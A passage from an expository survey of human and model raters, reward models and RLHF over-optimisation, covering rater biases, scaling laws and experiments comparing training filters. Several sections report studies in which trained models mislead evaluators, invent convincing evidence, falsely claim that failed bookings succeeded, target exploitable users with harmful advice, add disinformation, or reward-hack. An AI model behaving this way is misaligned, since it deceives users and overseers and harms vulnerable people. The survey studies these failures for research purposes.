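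Training raters seems to help. The in-house raters in *Play Favorites* (2025) were trained in the evaluation guidelines. All three raters of an output gave the same verdict 81% of the time, and they matched a more experienced team on 91% of judgements. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, because the labels were very unevenly distributed.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, because adding raters to a majority vote reduces random error but amplifies any bias they share. If five raters each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better output, the majority picks it 68% of the time. If a shared bias instead gives each a 60% chance of picking the worse output, the majority picks the worse one 68% of the time.

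### Agreement with the user's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To see whether raters reward it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

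$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The fitted $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favour the feature when everything else on the list is equal.

The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Much of what the reward model learned may therefore be traits that somebody could write down. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthful responses were also more likely to win.

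Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to assess each claim a user made and grade how far each response agreed with it. The judge matched human labels on about 92% of the examples checked. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, with gaps in percentage points.

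| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Chatbot Arena looks worse because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid.

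*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared kinds of agreement in responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A small part of this sample comes from UltraFeedback, whose labels GPT-4 wrote, so the result doesn't reflect only human preferences.

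*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already present before preference training. A preference for agreement in the data therefore doesn't establish where a model's sycophancy comes from.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave each model a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained a factual error, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

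| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The error rate they found was more than half the researchers' figure for cautious wording, but less than a tenth of it for authoritative wording. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, but this doesn't explain why crowdworkers found more errors in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are an imperfect standard.

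Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall scores. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confident wording raised the scores or better answers tended to sound more confident.

### Length and formatting

In the same study, people scored longer outputs higher, up to the length at which repetition became a problem. This preference is hard to classify as a bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. The formatting test in *Judging the Judges* avoids this difficulty by keeping the content the same. Its two raters chose the markdown version 57% of the time overall (63% for one and 50% for the other). With only 60 verdicts, that is consistent with no preference.

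Chatbot Arena deals with style statistically, by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_j \beta_j z_j\Big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and each $z_j$ is a difference in style between their responses, such as length or the number of headings. Suppose one model wins 58% of its votes against another, a lead of about 0.32 on this scale. If its responses are longer, and votes between other models show that this much extra length adds 0.32 to a model's lead, the adjusted ranking ranks the two equally. The adjustment may also remove credit that a model deserves, since it treats useful length the same as padding.

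### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters also favour text that seems familiar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. To measure familiarity, the study uses the probability that a base model gives to a response, on the grounds that such a model has learned what ordinary text looks like. It then writes a rater's score as

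$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward familiarity for its own sake.

The researchers estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. $\alpha$ was clearly positive with both base models, at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 and 0.65 for GLM 4.5. A response that was one standard deviation more familiar than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, or about a 59% chance.

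Of two equally correct responses, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, in which case the estimate of $\alpha$ would include the effect of those qualities. *Verbalized Sampling* checks four more datasets and finds that base models give the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. But this check doesn't hold correctness constant, and in one of the four datasets GPT-4 made all the choices.

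A 59% preference is weak, but repeated selection compounds it. This matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good and raters may pick the more familiar one.

### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater may reward a bad output without noticing what is wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that argued for it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the result is unlikely to be explained by a wish to have their own opinions confirmed.

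The obvious remedies are expertise, better tools and more time. Expertise alone did little in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), where PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. The claims included hidden test items with known answers, four in five of which contained a planted error. The specialists got 60.8% of these items right, compared with about 80% if they had rejected every one, although they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on them.

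The specialists did much better as auditors. Whenever an AI agent disagreed with the current label, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. The specialists reviewed the claims several times and also had better evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra time contributed. It also relied on agents that were trying to find the right answer. An agent that argued persuasively for a falsehood could mislead an auditor, just as persuasive false answers misled Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers.

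Raters who can use a search engine still miss factual errors if checking takes too long. Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but in ordinary outputs the checkers reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did.

### Raters who want something else

Raters' real preferences sometimes differ from what the developer wanted. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Giving them a search engine would probably not have changed this, because the responses pleased them whether or not the advice was good.

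The remedy here is to change who judges, or how much each judgement counts. Someone outside a quarrel has less reason to enjoy hearing that one side was right. The results on invalid moral claims fit this explanation, since raters favored agreement most in Chatbot Arena, where they judged answers to their own questions, and least in Community Alignment. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, languages and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims, but they didn't test this by training a model on such data.

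### Instructions that ask for the wrong thing

Raters who are asked which answer is better may judge something other than accuracy, even when the developer wants accurate answers. Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores from one group of raters with the errors marked by another group. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and much more than factual errors or departures from the information in the prompt did.

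This could mean that the scorers missed the errors or that they didn't care about them. The error-checkers also gave an overall score after going through the list, and their scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than the scorers' did. This suggests that being asked to look for errors also led people to give them more weight.

When raters score each quality separately, the scores still tend to affect one another. To test this, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but should have been no less accurate than the others. Raters correctly marked them down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, apparently because a bad first impression influenced the other scores. Clearer instructions, worked examples and trained raters might reduce this effect.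 The trained raters in *Play Favorites* were at least 84% accurate on every quality they scored, though that doesn't rule out the same effect.

### What raters catch, and how model judges compare

Raters also notice many problems without a rule to follow. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who had no list of errors still gave lower scores to outputs with six of the ten kinds of error. The other four kinds each appeared in under 1% of outputs, too few to show much of an effect. When one response in a pair answered the wrong prompt, raters ranked it lower more than 97% of the time. Such a response can be fluent, well formatted and true, so a program that checks only those qualities would accept it.

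Developers increasingly use model judges instead, because they are far cheaper. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a textbook chapter, offers a rule of thumb for choosing between them: human labels have high noise and low bias, while model-written labels have low noise and high bias. The difference matters because averaging removes only noise. If a judge's scores are off by $b$ on average and have random noise with standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error of the mean of $k$ independent scores is

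$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

Suppose people have bias $b = 0.2$ and noise $s = 1$, and a model judge has $b = 0.5$ and $s = 0.3$. With one score each, the model is much more accurate: its error is 0.34, against 1.04 for people. When five or more scores are averaged, people are more accurate. A reward model fitted to many single judgements similarly averages out their noise, but it still learns their bias.

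The evidence on noise mostly supports the rule. In *TaP*, model judges agreed with one another over 90% of the time on 300 samples, while people agreed nearly 80% of the time on the same samples. The models may agree partly because they share habits. On the pairs with identical content, four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* chose markdown 17 to 40 points more often than the two human raters did. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists other known habits, including a preference for longer answers, their own writing and predictable text. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that model judges also strongly prefer creative writing by reasoning models.

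Human raters are still more biased than "low bias" suggests. Like model judges, they prefer long and familiar text, and they miss most errors in confident prose. The description is more accurate when it compares people with model judges, and more accurate for style than for facts.

The chapter's practical advice is to send hard cases to people and leave the rest to models. One small study, *Poli-Bias* (2026), supports this for questions of interpretation. Two master's students and two model judges scored 50 pairs of outputs for political bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students' agreement with each other was 0.81 on an ordinary selection of pairs, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.69. On pairs selected for disagreement, the students' agreement was 0.67 and Claude's was 0.24. The advice suits hard factual claims less well, because unaided people do worst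 on those, and the specialists in *DeepFact* became reliable only when they had a model's evidence to consult.

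## Training experiments with human rankings and learned reward models

Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020, using summaries of Reddit posts, that training on human preferences can make a model much better even when no program can check its output.

### Summaries trained on people's choices

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on about 123,000 posts whose authors had added a short summary, training the models to write similar summaries. They collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and used them for RLHF. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the post author's own in 61% of comparisons. They preferred the summary from a model ten times as large, trained only on the post authors' summaries, in 43%.

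The trained models also wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowers their win rate by about 5 points, which leaves the 6.7-billion-parameter version at about 65%. Length explains about a third of that model's lead over ordinary fine-tuning.

The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time. Fitting a reward model to human rankings can therefore strengthen a bias in them as well as reproduce it.

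The summaries that posters wrote for their own posts were a fairly weak baseline, since raters gave full marks to only 23% of them, compared with 45% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries. Labeling also took thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on those would have worked as well.

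They also tested how far this kind of training can go by training a series of summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so that some summarisers stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters liked the summaries less and less, until its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. Quality also peaked and then fell when summaries were selected by ROUGE, a hand-coded measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, and this peak came sooner and was lower.

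### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training so hard against an imperfect score that the true quality falls. Measuring it precisely would take more human labels than most developers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters plays the part of the raters. Its score counts as the true score.
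2. It labels 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scores higher.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these labels. They are the proxies.
4. A language model optimises its outputs against one proxy, and the large reward model scores the results.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model stays as it is and the proxy picks the best of $n$ outputs. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Under both methods, the true score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the true score:

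$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in true score over the starting model, in standard deviations. $\alpha$ sets the gain per unit of distance before over-optimisation begins, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. For best-of-$n$, the number of samples determines the distance, because $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

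For a made-up proxy with $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$, picking the best of 16 outputs gains 0.99 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 outputs and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. In general, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

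Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true scores are normally distributed too. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

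The true score rises more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls. If the two variances are equal, it rises half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons the proxy learned from, it may give a high score to an answer that is far too long.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

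Larger proxies allowed a higher peak score. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. The two peaked at almost the same distance.

More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times added nothing. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule linking the amount of data to $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

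Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the highest true score that a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ random draws from such a curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average when $N$ is large. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, which limits how good a response the labels can identify. If a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the model may move a KL distance of at most $K$, the gain can't exceed

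$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Only more comparisons can, and they raise it slowly. When $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true score that each proxy allowed grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The pattern held when they sampled the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but are less clear on whether growth follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$, since both fit the results for the smallest proxy about equally well.

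The later work supports the basic picture and adds the missing rule for data, but Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted a model's outputs without training it. They also cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers often stop training after a few passes through the prompts, so the speed of improvement matters as well as peak performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, doesn't determine this speed.

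Suppose a reward model gives gibberish −1 and every fluent answer a score between 0.50 and 0.51, with better answers scoring slightly higher. It ranks the answers perfectly, but a language model that writes only fluent answers gets almost the same reward for all of them, so training improves it slowly. As in the theory of selection, improvement depends on how much the scores vary among the outputs the model writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the reward over those outputs. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

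They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the true scores. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and other models' outputs. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. The table shows some of these rewards, adjusted to the same overall scale.

| Reward used in training | Variance on the model's outputs | Accuracy on the model's outputs |
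|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted only to the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy fitted only to other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores improved the model much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes, one proxy worked better than the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These figures are based on only a handful of rewards.

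With longer training, optimizing for proxies stopped helping sooner than optimizing for the true scores, and sometimes the true score began to fall. High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help without accuracy. Among four public reward models, training with the one that had the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but not the true score. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model being trained, so a benchmark that gives a single ranking of reward models can mislead developers.

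Reward scores that are close together are a problem in gradual training but not in best-of-$n$, which uses only the ranking. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for best-of-$n$.

### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

These experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they can't show whether training also exploits people's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

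In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it using either a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes or one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. There was too little human data to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This is technically an explicit filter, but it matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other. Ten students with programming experience then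 had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. False positives are wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | False positives, before and after |
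|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the second case, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote, which its faulty programs tended to pass. In one example, evaluators accepted a program that passed only 27% of the full test suite. They had quickly spotted the error in the untrained model's version, which passed 58%.

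Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The evaluators did not put in less effort on the trained models' outputs, and 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the models were trained. The models were also capable of improving. When they were trained on the true answers instead, their accuracy rose and they misled people far less often.

The results come from small models, two tasks and evaluators with limited time, who might have caught more of the errors if they had checked for longer. Wen and colleagues expect the problem to extend to other tasks because human weaknesses remain, but they didn't vary the evaluators' skill or try feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong.

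### Training on users' approval

Unlike most paid raters, users reveal a good deal about themselves to the model in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each output rather than paired comparisons, and repeated the training on fresh conversations. In preliminary experiments, a form of self-training on selected outputs gave similar results.

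The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, also played the users. There were four settings:

- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted to do something harmful and approved of answers that supported it. The model learned to encourage them, even towards violence or drug use.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
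- Users were unsure whether to take a harmful step, such as trying smoking, and were happier afterwards if they took it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users raised political questions and liked agreement. The model learned to agree with even extreme views.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users easy to exploit in this way. Even when only 2% of users were easy to exploit, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Good feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this, because a model that can tell the two groups apart can raise its score with one group without lowering it with the other.

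Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently on these tests than the original model.

No real users took part in Williams and colleagues' experiments. They argue that testing such behaviour on real people would be costly and possibly unethical, and that the result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful advice. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found a milder effect with real evaluators even though the models knew nothing about them personally. These are good reasons to take the mechanism seriously, but they don't establish how many real users would reward harmful advice, or whether a model could identify them as easily as it did from written character descriptions. Williams and colleagues also call the setting about harmful steps unrealistic.

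### Selecting outputs by audience vote

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simple form of self-training, in which a model trains on the outputs an audience prefers. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different backgrounds, each of whom chose the version they preferred. The model trained on the version that most of them chose, including the reasoning that led to it.

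After one round, El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task. The simulated audience chose the trained models' messages between 50.1% and 56.3% of the time. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

| Task and behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9%, 1.4% | 2.3%, 2.4% |
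| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 30.0% | 23.0%, 24.5% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7%, 7.0% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7%, 4.0% | 7.8%, 6.6% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.7% | 1.0%, 1.2% |

El and Zou also tried a method that trained the model to predict the voters' comments as well. Across both methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. This consistency is more persuasive than the individual figures, many of which are based on small counts. For example, if each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's 57% relative rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 pitches to about 15.

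The figures in the abstract make gains in sales and votes look more closely tied to harmful content than they are. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training on the votes alone and the deception figure from training that also used the comments. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. After training on votes, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, so the audience may not have been rewarding the false claims.

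The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is also larger than selection alone should produce. One round of picking from pairs can at most double the share of any kind of output, but this share rose about 2.4 times. Chance or the fine-tuning itself must account for the rest. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations.

To address doubts about simulated audiences, El and Zou repeated the experiments with voters defined by demographic profiles instead of personal backgrounds, and tested one trained model on real people. Participants chose its sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but it doesn't show that people would have selected the same harmful content during training.

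### Limiting the distance from the starting model

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, which only kept the model from moving as far. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

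A developer still has to decide how far to optimize, and can't rely on the proxy's score because it keeps rising after actual quality peaks. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the safe distance grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A limit that works for one method may not suit another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. In practice, finding the peak requires an independent measure, such as new human judgements like those Stiennon and colleagues collected.

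### Fresh labels each round

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model to new comparisons as the language model changes. If a run of total distance $d$ consists of $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final true score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\,d\log k.$$

With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a single run peaks at 0.74 when $d = 7.4$ and falls to 0.70 by $d = 10$. Two stages of length 5 would reach 1.39. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

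Razin and colleagues' experiments with proxy reward models provide some support. The proxy fitted only to the language model's own outputs ranked those outputs more accurately than the proxy fitted only to other models' outputs, and gave them more widely separated scores. Training with proxies that were accurate only on other models' text worked poorly and tended to lead to reward hacking.

New labels correct a reward model that has drifted from the raters' judgments, but they can't correct errors in those judgments. If evaluators accept 70% of a model's wrong answers, as they did in one of Wen and colleagues' tests, another round of their labels will mostly reward the same errors.

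### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, usually fitted to the same comparisons from different random starting points. Suppose one answer gets scores of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 from three of these models, and a second gets 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0. The second has the higher average only because of the 4.0. Ranking by the lowest score favours the first, so a model in training gains less from an output that only one reward model overrates.

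In the experiments that Aouad and colleagues cite, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models help against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. A partial effect is to be expected, because reward models fitted to the same choices share many of the same errors. If all three models score longer outputs higher, the lowest of their scores is inflated too. Ensembles may have the further benefit of being less likely to give all of a model's outputs nearly the same score, which Razin and colleagues suggest but did not test.

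### Screening the training data

Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats fell only slightly, although the model did better on standard safety tests.

The second used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

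## Direct comparisons: the same model trained under different filters

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of filter and used different models and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies trained the same model on the same questions and changed only the filter.

### Answer checks and reward models on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, the word problems that GPT-J mostly failed even after STaR. In each round the model wrote 96 candidates and trained on those that a filter selected. They compared three filters:

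- The answer check kept solutions whose final number matched the known answer, as STaR does.
- The outcome reward model predicted, after each step of a solution, whether the final answer would be right. Its training labels came from the answer check. It selected the highest-scoring solution to each problem.
- The process reward model predicted whether the steps so far were correct. Its labels came from people, who marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. The model wrote 96 candidates for each step, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution.

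Answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong final answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. Raters estimated reasoning error from 200 problems per model. In the tests below, each model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and a reward model chose among them.

| Starting model | Filter in training | Answer error | Reasoning error |
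|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five worked examples | None | 27.8% | – |
| Prompted with five worked examples | Answer check | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted with five worked examples | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Answer check | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
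| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last row the process reward model also chose the test answers. Without further training, that arrangement gave 14.1% and 3.5%.

The outcome reward model more than halved the reasoning error of the model that started from five examples. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the answer-check labels it was trained on. This is probably because the easiest way to predict whether a solution will end in the right number is to judge whether its steps make sense. A learned filter can therefore be better than the rule that labelled its training data, though this may be true only of GSM8K.

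The outcome reward model's advantage over the answer check depends on how the raters' marks are counted. If one rater's mark is enough to count a reasoning error, the error rate is 22.8% for the answer check and 8.4% for the reward model. If both raters must agree, the rates are 2.1% and 2.6%. The filters also kept different amounts of data, since the answer check kept every matching solution and the reward model kept one per problem.

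The choice of filter made little difference to the model that had already learned from human solutions. Uesato and colleagues conclude that training directly on answer correctness leaves a reasoning error of at least 12.4%, but they also report 3.7% for this model. The error was that low largely because a reward model chose the test answers. When a majority vote chose them instead, the error was 12.1%.

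Later experiments showed that training with a process reward model can lead to reward hacking. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model scored its whole solutions during reinforcement learning. Using the reward model only when every attempt at a question had failed avoided the problem.

### A rule backed by a model judge

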